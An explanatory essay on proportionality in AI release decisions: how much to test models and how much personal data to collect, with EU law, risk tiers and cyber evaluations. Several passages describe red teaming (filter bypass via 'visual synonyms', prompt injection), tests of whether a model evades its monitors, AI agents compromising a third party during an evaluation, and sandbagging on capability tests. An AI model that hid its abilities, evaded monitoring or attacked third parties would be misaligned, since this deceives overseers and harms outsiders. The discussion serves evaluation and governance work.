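# Proportionality in AI release decisions: how much to test and how much personal data to collect

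## What a release decision involves and what proportionality requires

Proportionality is the principle that precautions should match the harm a system could do. In a release decision, a company chooses whether to make an AI system available, to whom, and under what conditions. This includes deciding, before release, how hard to attack the system in search of failures and how much personal data to collect about the people who test it, use it or are affected by it. The company may be a developer, which builds the model, or a deployer, which uses someone else's model in its own product, such as a bank's customer-service chatbot.

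### From a finished model to its users

After training a model and before releasing it to outside users, a company tests it, reviews the results and decides who may have access. The company then monitors the model once people are using it. In practice these stages overlap, and testing often starts before the model is finished.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two versions of its Claude model, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, documents one such release. (A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards.) Anthropic saved snapshots of the model during training and tested several of them. One was a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards, because a model that refuses dangerous questions shows testers little of what it could do if somebody got past the refusals. Anthropic's staff ran most of the tests. Outside evaluators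 ran others, and Anthropic considered their findings when it judged the risk and decided to launch.

Many of these tests were red teaming, a structured attempt to make a system fail or cause harm before real users do. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes manual red teaming, in which people write the attacks, from automated red teaming, in which another model generates them and sometimes grades the answers. Developers often combine the two. When OpenAI was preparing its image generator DALL-E, red teamers found that they could get sexually explicit pictures past the filters with "visual synonyms", descriptions of innocent things that look like the forbidden ones. OpenAI strengthened the filters before deploying the system.

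Someone then has to interpret the test results. Anthropic concluded that its new model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic acknowledged some uncertainty and kept the previous model's biological safeguards in place. It released a single set of model weights in two forms. Fable 5.1 is open to the general public and blocks certain requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those blocks, and only people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted can access it directly.

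Review can also slow a release. *Path to Astra* (2026) says OpenAI held back parts of the development and release of its GPT-6 Astra model for several weeks while it strengthened and tested protections. Astra had reached "Critical", a level on OpenAI's scale of dangerous capabilities, for its ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws. OpenAI had said in August that government agencies and selected safety organisations would also test the model. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI then released the model in steps. A limited set of organisations got access first, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers followed within days. Only a small group of trusted testers got the strongest cybersecurity functions.

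Monitoring extends testing to real conditions. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company monitors every external use in which Astra operates software tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost". Automated classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions and can halt a task. Both companies are describing their own conduct and choose what to include.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out much the same sequence as a written procedure. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to identify the large-scale, or "systemic", risks of their most advanced models, analyse each risk and decide whether it is acceptable. If a risk is not acceptable, they add safeguards and repeat the steps. They do this at least once before placing a model on the market, and they keep monitoring afterwards. The Commission describes the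 Code as a voluntary tool for meeting duties under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the process also applies before a significant update, so one model may go through several release decisions.

### Where personal data comes in

Personal data is information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Examples include a name, a recording of someone's voice, and a chat in which a user mentions an employer and an illness. EU law gives the most protection to special category data, which includes health, ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation and biometrics that identify a person. Both kinds of data can enter a release at several points, some easy to overlook.

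Personal data collection starts with the testers. Ahmad and colleagues write that the ideal make-up of a red team may vary by professional background, education, gender, age, location and language. The reasoning is sound, since similar people tend to miss similar things, but a developer that wants to confirm it has such a mix must ask its testers for these details and record them.

Test sets are a less obvious way to collect personal data. OpenAI tested Astra partly on difficult requests that real users had typed in production. Unless someone removes the identifying details, such requests can put names, diagnoses or family quarrels into a file that engineers reuse for years. Test sets can also draw on data from the testers themselves. OpenAI used the voices and accents of people who red-teamed GPT-4o, an earlier model that can speak, to help build later evaluations across a range of voices.

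Bias tests raise the most sensitive questions. Ahmad and colleagues suggest asking whether a model shows bias by race, ethnicity, religion or political affiliation, particularly if someone might use it in hiring, education or lending. Testers can use fictional applicants to answer some of this. Measuring how a system treats real groups may require special category data about real people, which Article 4a of the AI Act allows to a limited extent.

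Besides testing, a release decision can involve collecting data about users. A company has to learn something about who applicants are to vet them for a less restricted model, and monitoring for misuse involves analyzing conversations. OpenAI says it has improved how its safeguards handle context across conversations, because an attacker can split a harmful project into harmless-looking pieces. A provider has to keep at least some information from one conversation to connect it with the next.

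### The three questions of EU law

EU law has a general test for whether a burden is justified. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) explains it for non-lawyers. A measure must be *suitable*, meaning it serves a legitimate aim and has at least some minimum effect. It must be *necessary*, meaning no less restrictive measure would work equally well. And it must be *balanced*, meaning its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit. Several of these researchers work at the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most advanced models, but the Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) carries a disclaimer that the proportionality paper does not represent the office's views.

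The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has written guidelines for legislators whose proposals would limit privacy. Under these guidelines (EDPS, 2019), legislators assess necessity first. A measure that is not necessary goes no further, so they do not need to weigh its benefits against its harms. Lawyers use "proportionality" both for the whole test and for this weighing of benefits and harms alone.

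For that last step, the EDPS (2020) lists questions to ask about any proposed use of data, including what type of data it involves, how long it would last, and whether the data could reveal precise details of people's private lives. If an answer is unfavourable, the designers can reduce the amount of data, add an expiry date or provide for oversight, and then reassess the measure rather than abandon it.

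A dispute about train tickets shows how this works. SNCF Connect, which sells French rail tickets online, required every customer to choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame". An association called Mousse complained to the French data protection authority, which rejected the complaint, and Mousse took the matter to court. The case reached the EU's highest court, whose reasoning appears in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *GDPR and rail transport* (2025). (The GDPR, or General Data Protection Regulation, is the EU's main privacy law.)

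The company wanted the title so that it could personalise its commercial messages. Asking for a title helps with that, so the practice would probably pass on suitability. The problem was necessity, because the railway could greet everybody in neutral, inclusive language, which the Court considered workable and less intrusive. On balancing, the Court noted that customers' rights may prevail over the company's interest, particularly where there is a risk of discrimination on grounds of gender identity. The judges applied the GDPR's own legal grounds for processing data rather than these three headings, but their reasoning fits the headings closely. They left the final ruling to the French Council of State, which has to follow their interpretation.

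The judgment also covers data minimisation, the rule that matters most for developers. It requires that personal data be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purposes of the processing. The Court treats this rule as an expression of proportionality. The rule covers ordinary data as well as the special categories, and the Court applied it to a box marked "Mr" or "Ms" on a ticket form.

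### Who bears the burden

The same three questions apply to a safety test and to a request for someone's date of birth, but testing mostly burdens the developer, while collecting data mainly burdens the people whom the data describes. Mougan and colleagues list the burdens of an evaluation as interference with the provider's business, its infrastructure and its users' experience, along with computing power, time and staff. Ahmad and colleagues warn that external red teaming takes so much time and money that smaller organisations may not manage it at scale. People whose data is collected face exposure, discrimination or a leak, and they usually have no say in the release.

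The division has exceptions. Red teamers work with harmful material, which Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge can cause psychological harm. Delaying a release keeps a useful product from its users. A badly contained test can also harm outsiders. OpenAI's account of Astra refers to an earlier incident in which AI agents compromised a third party's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. Collecting data also burdens the developer, which must store and protect what it gathers. Still, the distinction holds as a rule of thumb.

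A model's risk tier reflects the harm it could do and sets the safeguards it needs. Placing a model in a high tier directly supports testing it more. If the model might help somebody attack a power grid, another well-chosen test can expose a weakness or strengthen the case that the safeguards work, and the developer pays most of the cost.

A high tier gives much weaker support for collecting data. A model's danger may be a good reason to check who is asking for unrestricted hacking tools, since the check makes it less likely that a criminal gets them, but it is no reason to record a red teamer's religion. Each piece of data must reduce a particular risk, and collecting less data must not work as well. OpenAI takes roughly this approach to accounts it assesses as higher risk, though it may not identify the right accounts. The model refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from these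 accounts, and the monitoring systems take in more context.

Developers have good reason to keep records, because nobody knows in advance which ones will matter after an accident. The Code of Practice warns that information about the lead-up to a serious incident may be scattered, overwritten or lost by the time a company notices. These are reasonable arguments for collecting more widely, but they don't settle which records to keep. A log of model versions, safeguard settings and system errors may explain a failure without identifying anybody. Where an investigation would need personal data, the developer still has to say why, and for how long.

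The distinction matters more because developers have opposite incentives for testing and data collection. A developer pays for its own tests and gains from an early launch, so it has a constant incentive to under-test, which means releasing a model on evidence too weak for the safety claim that the release relies on. It also has an incentive to over-collect, which means gathering or keeping personal data that neither the release decision nor its safeguards need, because much of the harm falls on other people. A company that responded to every high-risk model with more testing and more data collection would look careful but would get the decision about data wrong.

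### Whom the law binds

EU law addresses the two burdens under different rules. The general principle of proportionality binds public authorities. Mougan and colleagues apply it to the regulator, which should not demand an expensive evaluation where a cheaper one would provide the same information. This limits what the regulator can require but leaves the developer free to do more. The developer's duty to evaluate comes from the AI Act.

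Data minimisation, by contrast, applies to the company itself whenever it acts as a data controller, meaning the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A developer can therefore run twice as many tests as the regulator asks for without giving a reason, as long as the extra tests do not involve personal data, but it needs a reason to collect twice as much personal data.

The courts' approach also differs somewhat. Regulators have some discretion when a decision depends on complex technical evidence, as decisions about AI evaluations generally do. But the Court has held, as the EDPS points out, that even the EU legislature may have less discretion when a measure interferes with fundamental rights such as privacy, depending on the right and how serious the interference is.

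Outside the EU, proportionality in release decisions is mostly a matter of policy, though some legal limits exist. The Council of Europe, whose membership extends beyond the EU, has written proportionate data processing into its modernised data protection convention, and Anthropic lists California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act among the regimes it must satisfy. But companies largely decide for themselves how much testing a given model needs. According to Anthropic's system card, the company may skip its most laborious investigations for some models that do not push the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment of the risk. These investigations include uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. The reasoning resembles proportionality in European law, but Anthropic adopted it as company policy and can revise it.

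## Setting the risk tier of a deployment

Before a company can match its precautions to a risk, it has to estimate the risk. Many companies and regulators do this by sorting systems into risk tiers. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025) calls for them to specify each tier's safeguards in advance. Deciding in advance is valuable because a company with a finished model and waiting customers has a strong incentive to judge the risk acceptable.

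### What goes into a tier

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) shows that every part of this definition leaves room for choice.

The probability of harm depends on whether a company counts it per conversation or across all conversations. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation out of a million, any one user faces a tiny risk, but the chatbot will give such advice about ten times a year if it holds ten million conversations. The estimate should therefore include the number of people a system reaches. Gasiola and colleagues warn that companies may pick whichever way of counting suits them.

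Access affects probability too. A model that only vetted security researchers can use gives criminals fewer chances than one that anybody can open in a browser. Caputo and colleagues want companies to estimate how likely attackers are to get past the safeguards or steal the model, and what they would do next. Governments may be better able than AI companies to supply some of this information, such as what malicious groups can do.

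Severity depends partly on how reversible the harm is. A bank that wrongly freezes an account can unfreeze it, but nobody can take back a medical file once it has spread online. If a harm is reversible, the company can correct some mistakes after release, which makes a lower tier easier to defend.

The simplest way to combine the probability and severity of harms is expected risk. A company multiplies the probability of each possible harm by its severity and adds up the results. This can rank a possible disaster below a much milder harm. A system with a 50% chance of causing a harm of severity 2 has an expected risk of 1, while a system with a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a harm of severity 10,000 has an expected risk of only 0.1. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act considers severity before probability. For example, the Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public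 places, with some exceptions, however rarely it might cause harm.

If a company with poor evidence assigns zero probability to any harm it has never observed, it can lower its tier by looking less hard for harms. If it uses the highest plausible estimate instead, it has to gather better evidence to justify a lower tier. Caputo and colleagues propose a safety buffer, a margin of error that keeps borderline systems from being placed in a lower tier. They would make the buffer larger where measurement is less reliable and where the possible harm is greater.

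### The two classifications in EU law

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks of their use and general-purpose models according to their capabilities (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). The Act prohibits some uses, allows high-risk uses but imposes heavy duties on them, requires only disclosure for some others, and imposes no duties on the rest.

Mondaq's *Article 6 de l’AI Act* sets out two routes into the high-risk category. One covers products, and safety components of products, that already need an outside safety assessment, such as certain medical devices and lifts. The other covers a list of uses in eight areas, including employment, access to credit, policing and border control. The same technology can fall into different categories depending on its purpose. For example, employers may not use software to infer workers' emotions except for medical or safety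 reasons, and Gasiola and colleagues place those excepted uses in the high-risk category.

Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?* lists the duties that come with high-risk status: risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping and human oversight. The provider must test the system against measures and thresholds it set beforehand. The training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people concerned, and the provider must examine the data for bias. The system must also log its own operation, and companies must keep the logs for at least six months. Logs from a recruitment tool will usually contain personal data, so in this case the tier does create a reason to keep some, but only what somebody would need to trace how the system worked.

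Most of these duties are not yet in force. After amendments in 2026, the rules for the listed uses will apply from 2 December 2027 and those for products from 2 August 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*. The delay is partly due to missing technical standards. European Parliament Research found that by October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management.

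A separate class covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of computing work. The developer must then evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties require a lot of testing but comparatively little personal data. For example, an evaluator needs no information about real users to test whether a model writes working attack code.

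### Thresholds that developers set

OpenAI has two main risk tiers, High and Critical. A High model could make existing threats worse, while a Critical one could create new ways to cause serious harm, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI’s Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold. Here’s why it matters*. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a High model needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. A Critical model also needs them during development, even if the company never plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards. OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice, though a board committee oversees their decisions.

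According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches Critical for cybersecurity if it can independently discover unknown flaws in secure systems, or if it can plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) illustrates the testing that a model at this level receives. OpenAI tried to talk Astra out of its refusals, in single messages and over longer conversations, and tested it against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. OpenAI also tested whether Astra would exploit a honeypot, a planted temptation, while working on hard hacking problems, and whether Astra could evade the systems that monitor it. The process involves personal data mainly when OpenAI vets the trusted testers.

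Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with making known weapons, and CB-2 with developing new ones. The findings in its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 put the model between the two. To establish this, Anthropic had to test how much the model helps people of different skill levels. The result is a reason to vet customers who want fewer biology blocks, but not those who want help with a spreadsheet.

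The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, links tier and data more explicitly. It is a template for developers, based mainly on the EU's Code of Practice. A model reaches the cyber tier when it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, a company needs security that would stop most attackers from stealing it, and before release it must set up identity checks for users who want the model's advanced cyber functions. METR cautions that these safeguards may not be enough for the tier.

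### Canada's four levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal departments that use software to make or support decisions about people. A department completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, about the decision, the people it affects and the data involved. The score places the project at one of four levels, and strong safeguards can lower the score somewhat. Level I decisions have little or no impact, and their effects are usually brief and reversible. Level II decisions have moderate effects that are probably reversible. Level III decisions have a high impact that is difficult to reverse, and Level IV decisions have a very high impact that is irreversible.

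The requirements rise with the level. From Level II, qualified experts must review the system. At Levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision, and a Level IV system also needs approval from the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee. At every level, the department must test for unintended bias before launch and check that its data are relevant, accurate and up to date. A higher level does not authorise the department to collect more information about the people it serves, because Canadian privacy law governs that separately.

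### Why one scale is not enough

These tier systems measure different things. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Calibrate Accountability Inputs to Risk Levels* (2024) distinguishes tiers based on an AI system's effects on safety or rights from tiers based on its capabilities. OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds concern dangerous capabilities. Canada's levels mostly concern how an official decision affects the person who receives it. The EU covers both under separate rules.

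A model that could aid a cyberattack and a system that screens job applicants may both be high risk. Harm from the cyber model would be rare and perhaps catastrophic. It would come from a few malicious users, or from the model acting outside its instructions, and would fall on people who may never have used the model. The screening system can do harm while working exactly as its owner intended. Each unfair rejection is a smaller harm, but the system could reject people unfairly every day, and they may never find out why they were rejected.

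The cyber model needs testing by skilled attackers who try to break its safeguards and measure what it can do without those safeguards. The screening system needs comparisons of how it treats similar applicants from different groups, and a check that its scores relate to the job. It also needs some security testing, since an applicant could hide instructions in a CV, but even a perfect result on that test would not show whether the system marks down women who took time off to raise children.

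The personal data needed for the two systems differ just as much. A company may need to check who uses the cyber model's strongest functions. To find bias in the screening system, it may need data on applicants' sex or ethnicity, subject to strict legal limits. If a company put both systems in one "high" tier with one list of safeguards, it would probably test the wrong things and collect data it had no use for.

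A single product can also need both ratings. If an employer builds its screening system on Astra, OpenAI's Critical rating applies to the model and the AI Act's high-risk category applies to the use. A weaker model would reduce the risk of a cyberattack, but it could leave the hiring decisions just as unfair or make them worse.

### Whether tiers should use numbers

Caputo and colleagues favour quantitative tiers where possible, following practice in nuclear safety and aviation. A company would state the chance of a given amount of harm, measured for example in lives or money. In one of their illustrations, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. Without such figures, two companies can both call a risk "high" and mean different things. With them, a company can also see whether a safeguard makes harm less likely or less severe, and compare its effect with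 its cost.

Cybersecurity is one of the more promising areas for this approach. Specialists have a baseline from long experience of ordinary attacks, and many victims report incidents. Caputo and colleagues also expect AI to cause minor harms before major ones, because poorly protected systems are easier to break into. That assumption looks less reliable for a model like Astra, which can already find and exploit flaws across many well-protected systems.

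The main objection is that some estimates have error bars too wide to be useful. Suppose that experts put the yearly chance of a model contributing to a biological attack somewhere between one in ten million and one in a thousand. If the boundary between two tiers is one in 100,000, the estimate supports either tier. The company can prudently use the highest figure and choose the stricter tier, but it would then be choosing that tier because the experts know so little, and the numbers would have added little. Caputo and colleagues acknowledge that some error bars are unacceptably large, and name loss of control over an AI system as a harm whose severity is hard to estimate.

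Harms to individual rights also lack a common unit. Gasiola and colleagues cite a case in which an EU court ordered the European Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred abroad. That amount does not help much in comparing a leaked address with an unfair job rejection, let alone with damage to democracy. They suggest ranking such harms from less to more severe, as courts already do when they decide that one right outweighs another.

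Where risk can't be estimated in numbers, Caputo and colleagues would describe a set of harmful scenarios and base the tiers on how far each could come true. If that fails too, they would base the tiers on capabilities. This is a reasonable order, but capability tiers can look more precise than they are. METR's eight-hour threshold is a number, but it measures what a model can do, not how much harm would follow. Capability tests also give only a lower bound, because a better tester might have got more out of the model.

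### Tiers that are too low or too high

Companies usually classify their own systems, and a lower tier saves them money. Under the AI Act, a system on the high-risk list is exempt from the category if it poses no significant risk of harm. To qualify, it must perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a human has already completed, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or do preparatory work for a later assessment. A program that files incoming CVs by vacancy might qualify, but not if it also profiles applicants, because the exemption does not cover profiling.

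A company that claims the exemption has to justify it. Mondaq advises keeping a dated, written explanation for each system, since that is what an authority will check. The European Commission's draft guidelines also cover registration and monitoring for exempted systems, according to Mondaq's *EU Commission Opens Public Discussion On Draft Guidelines*. Gasiola and colleagues still worry about "risk hacking", in which a company chooses whichever measurement method yields the lowest tier. A system placed in too low a tier gets weaker tests, which may never produce the evidence needed to correct the mistake.

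Assigning a deployment too high a risk tier also has drawbacks. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI has also warned that Astra's safeguards may mistake legitimate activity for misuse and interrupt it, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. These drawbacks may be justified for Astra, but users of a model that did not need such safeguards would face the interruptions and closer monitoring for little benefit.

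The duties can also fall on the wrong organisation. Sixteen arbitral institutions told the Commission in July 2026 that its draft guidelines risked this, according to Mondaq. These institutions administer private legal disputes, but tribunals decide them. An institution that carried the duties for a tool used by a tribunal would therefore be answering for decisions it did not make.

When the evidence is unclear, a company has to choose whether to risk releasing an unsafe system or delaying a safe one. How far it should lean towards the higher tier depends on the loss ratio, which is the loss from the first mistake divided by the loss from the second. Caputo and colleagues think the benefits of a release should eventually count in setting tiers, but they would focus on harms until someone can measure benefits well enough to compare the two.

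### When to reassess

OpenAI acted on a provisional risk tier for Astra before it had finished evaluating the model. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. While evaluations continued, it paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and it confirmed the rating on 1 September. This delayed OpenAI somewhat, but the model was under tighter control during the weeks when nobody knew how dangerous it was.

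A tier can go out of date at any point in a model's life. For example, a model that was safe enough in an isolated laboratory may not be safe enough with internet access and millions of users. METR's template calls for lighter tests during development at each doubling of effective computing power, after each later phase of training, and before the developer gives more teams access to the model or adds new tools. It calls for a full assessment before release and after any material change. The developer repeats the full assessment at least every six months for its most capable models, with exceptions such as a model that has not changed since the last report. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to outside customers.

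The risk from a model can change even if the model stays the same, for example when a skilled criminal group appears or somebody publishes a new way past the safeguards. Caputo and colleagues recommend combining the existing test results with the new information about threats, which may avoid repeating every test. Better software around an old model can also give it new abilities. To keep retesting manageable, they suggest grouping models built with similar amounts of computing power and data and testing one from each group, although nobody has yet shown that such models improve in the same way.

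For systems that affect individual rights, a change of use matters most. An employer that starts using a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants has moved it into a high-risk category and may take on the duties of a provider under the AI Act. The Act is less strict about systems already in service. According to Mondaq, the high-risk rules will apply to systems that predate the 2027 and 2028 deadlines only if their design changes significantly. A recruitment tool from before December 2027 could therefore go from screening hundreds of applicants to millions without triggering those rules, as long as its design stayed the same. Its owner would still have good reason to reassess the tier, because the tool could harm thousands of times as many people.

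## Choosing the tests and what they must cover

Once a company has estimated the harm a system could do, it has to choose tests that could reveal that harm. Cheap tests may miss it, but spending more on testing may reveal little more. Mougan and colleagues apply the three questions of EU law to this choice, asking whether a test is suitable, necessary and balanced. They write for regulators, but a developer can use the same questions to plan its own tests.

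### What makes a test suitable

A suitable test provides at least a minimum of useful information about the risk. Mougan and colleagues judge this by whether the test is realistic, sensitive, specific and rigorous.

A realistic test reflects the conditions in which the harm would happen. Real hackers deal with incomplete information, odd system settings and unpredictable people, so a model that finds a flaw in twenty lines of tidy code may still fail in a company's network. A sensitive test detects meaningful changes in ability. If every recent model scores close to 100% or close to zero, the test can't show whether the newest one is more dangerous.

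A specific test concerns the risk in question. For example, a high mark in a university chemistry exam is weak evidence that a model could help somebody build a weapon. A rigorous test follows the rules of measurement science, so that it measures what it is meant to measure and gives consistent results when repeated.

These criteria are matters of degree and can conflict. A realistic simulation of an attack may be so expensive that the company can afford only five runs, too few to be very rigorous. Mougan and colleagues set no pass mark and would decide case by case, with advice from scientists. They also want evaluators to consider the whole path from the model's output to the harm, including who can use the model and what other software it is connected to.

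### Comparing burden with effectiveness

An evaluator decides whether a test is necessary by comparing it with the alternatives. Mougan and colleagues sort the burdens of testing into intrusiveness and resources. A test is intrusive if, for example, it interrupts the service or needs access to sensitive parts of the model. Resources include the cost of developing a test as well as the cost of running it. A set of hacking puzzles may take months to write but cost little to reuse, while a trial with human volunteers costs roughly the same each time.

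A graph can show the comparison, with burden on one axis and effectiveness on the other. Each testing method is a curve, and each point on the curve is one version of the method. The European Commission (2026) gives the example of a version that uses more samples or more advanced techniques. A test is on the Pareto frontier, the set of best available options, if no other test is at least as effective and less burdensome.

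Suppose a two-day test finds 60% of the flaws that evaluators planted in a trial system, and a five-day test also finds 60%. The five-day test is unnecessary. A ten-day test that finds 85% remains an option if no shorter test finds as many. The choice between the two-day and ten-day tests then depends on how dangerous the system might be.

Real tests rarely have a single effectiveness score. One test may be better at finding flaws in unfamiliar code and another at showing how reliably the model exploits them. Mougan and colleagues recommend comparing tests on several measures, allowing for uncertainty, and then judging whether the remaining differences matter for this risk. If they don't, the company needs only the cheaper test.

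On balancing, Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with cheap, unintrusive tests such as multiple-choice questions. A model that clearly fails a simplified task is unlikely to succeed at the real one. If the results are inconclusive or suggest a higher risk, or if the model scores close to the maximum, the evaluators move on to longer and more realistic tasks, perhaps giving the model access to tools. They stop when they are confident enough in their estimate of the risk. The precautionary principle in EU law also supports further testing while evidence is limited.

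### Three tests of hacking ability

Mougan and colleagues illustrate the method with a criminal who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software, whose code anybody can read. They compare three existing tests in which the model can repeatedly attempt hacking tasks in a controlled environment.

HonestCyberEval is the easiest and cheapest test. It shows the model the segments of code where the test's designers inserted flaws. Real attackers get no such help, so success is only a weak sign of danger. Failure is more informative, because a model that can't exploit a flaw after being shown where to look will probably struggle to find one by itself.

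BountyBench is closer to the work of professional security researchers. It includes a wider range of tasks from different stages of an attack, so models' scores are less likely to cluster near zero or perfect, and evaluators can see where a model gets stuck. But evaluators also have to set up and coordinate several systems and pay for more computing.

CyberGym covers a larger and more varied set of software flaws, and the whole process from discovering them to exploiting them. More examples of each task also give stronger statistical evidence. CyberGym appears to be the most expensive of the three.

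None of these tests covers every form of cyber misuse; they leave out cryptanalysis (the breaking of codes), for example. Mougan and colleagues still consider them suitable for this scenario, because they are realistic and specific enough and nothing suggests that they lack sensitivity or rigour. They also think each test is on the frontier at some level of effectiveness. A regulator might therefore require HonestCyberEval by default and move to BountyBench or CyberGym if there were signs of higher risk.

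The case study is a worked example with no measured costs or effectiveness scores, so the claim that all three tests are on the frontier rests on judgment. The right starting point also depends on what the company already knows. For a model like GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI has already placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity, HonestCyberEval would be mostly a waste of time because a good score is already expected.

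### What the Code of Practice requires

The European Commission's Code of Practice has a similar system of escalation. Under Measure 1.2, companies that sign the code run lighter tests at chosen points in a model's life. If the results are worrying, the companies test more widely or deeply, or start a full assessment.

The Code is stricter than the case study in requiring a full assessment before the model goes on the market, even after a good result on a light test. A company can still save effort by reusing earlier work that remains valid, or by using a less advanced method if that method can conclusively rule out the risk. It can also skip outside evaluation for a model that is similarly safe to one it has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error, and the company must not foresee any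 materially different way for it to cause the harm.

Measure 3.2 requires evaluations to be state of the art and to suit both the model and the risk. The Code's examples include question sets, practical tasks, red teaming and uplift trials. The measure also requires open-ended testing, because writing a fixed test requires knowing roughly what to look for.

The scientific standard in Appendix 3 requires evaluations to be internally valid, so that the result reflects the model and not a mistake in the set-up, externally valid, so that it holds outside the laboratory, and reproducible. These requirements correspond closely to "rigorous" and "realistic". Companies must also test their safeguards, in more depth where the release depends on them more. If a model is acceptable only because a filter blocks its answers about viruses, companies should test that filter extensively.

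Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 and that the Commission's enforcement powers would follow a year later. (The institute campaigns on the risks of advanced AI.)

### Low scores that prove little

A low score on an easy test is reassuring only if it reflects what the model can do. The model may have deliberately underperformed, which researchers call "sandbagging". It may also have refused the task, run out of time or lacked a tool that an attacker would give it, or a software bug may have cut it off.

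Escalation is vulnerable to all of these, because a low score ends the testing. A model that hid its abilities on HonestCyberEval would never be tested on CyberGym. Mougan and colleagues require a model to fail "convincingly and unambiguously" but don't discuss how to tell whether a failure is genuine.

The Code covers this under elicitation, which means getting the model to show what it can do. Evaluators should give the model enough computing time and suitable tools, improve their prompts and, where useful, train it further on the task. They must put in at least as much effort as the attackers they are worried about. Under the Code, companies should also fund engineers to look for bugs and refusals that have artificially lowered the scores. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' practices with these standards.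 The reported practices include flexible limits on how much text a model may produce in cyber tests, and giving it five attempts at some tasks related to biological and other weapons.

However, the Code exempts the lighter tests from Appendix 3, so the appendix's elicitation standard doesn't apply to the tests where an unexplained failure is most likely to stop an investigation early. The full assessment before release should catch some of these mistakes, but until then a company might be using a dangerous model internally.

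Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately hides an ability during a test, is harder to deal with than a bug. More attempts won't help if the model hides the ability each time, and removing its refusals won't necessarily change how it behaves on a test. Further training may bring out the ability, and the model's written reasoning may reveal an intention to fail, but neither method is certain to work. As a simple precaution, evaluators can compare the model's performance on related tasks. If it writes complex software for paying customers but fails beginners' hacking puzzles, they should doubt the hacking score. They could also occasionally check the screening by giving a demanding test to models that scored low on the easy one.

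### Small providers of dangerous models

Mougan and colleagues would weigh the burden of a test against the size and capacity of the provider. A €500,000 evaluation is a minor expense for OpenAI and could bankrupt a company with twenty employees. But a biological attack enabled by a model would do just as much harm if a small company had built it. If a regulator counts size directly when deciding how much testing is proportionate, it could end up requiring the least evidence from the provider with the fewest security staff.

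Whether a test is proportionate depends partly on how the developer plans to release the model and whether it caused its own difficulties. A developer that leaves only two days for testing because it has already announced a launch date has a weak argument that a ten-day test is too burdensome.

The Code's concessions to smaller companies mostly reduce their paperwork. These companies can write less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations. They still must not release a model unless its systemic risks are acceptable. If a company of any size can't find qualified outside evaluators, it has to take the extra uncertainty into account.

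A provider's size can reasonably affect how it obtains the evidence, but it shouldn't affect how much evidence a dangerous model needs. A small company could share testing equipment with others, as the Code encourages, or release the model to fewer people. If it can do neither and can't afford the tests, it should delay the release.

### What the tests should cover

Even an excellent test covers only part of what could go wrong. Coverage is the share of relevant harms, attack types, languages, users and settings that the tests include. Ahmad and colleagues suggest planning coverage around the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" The answers vary by product. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act independently, while misleading pictures and biased portrayals of people mattered more for its image generator,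 DALL-E 3.

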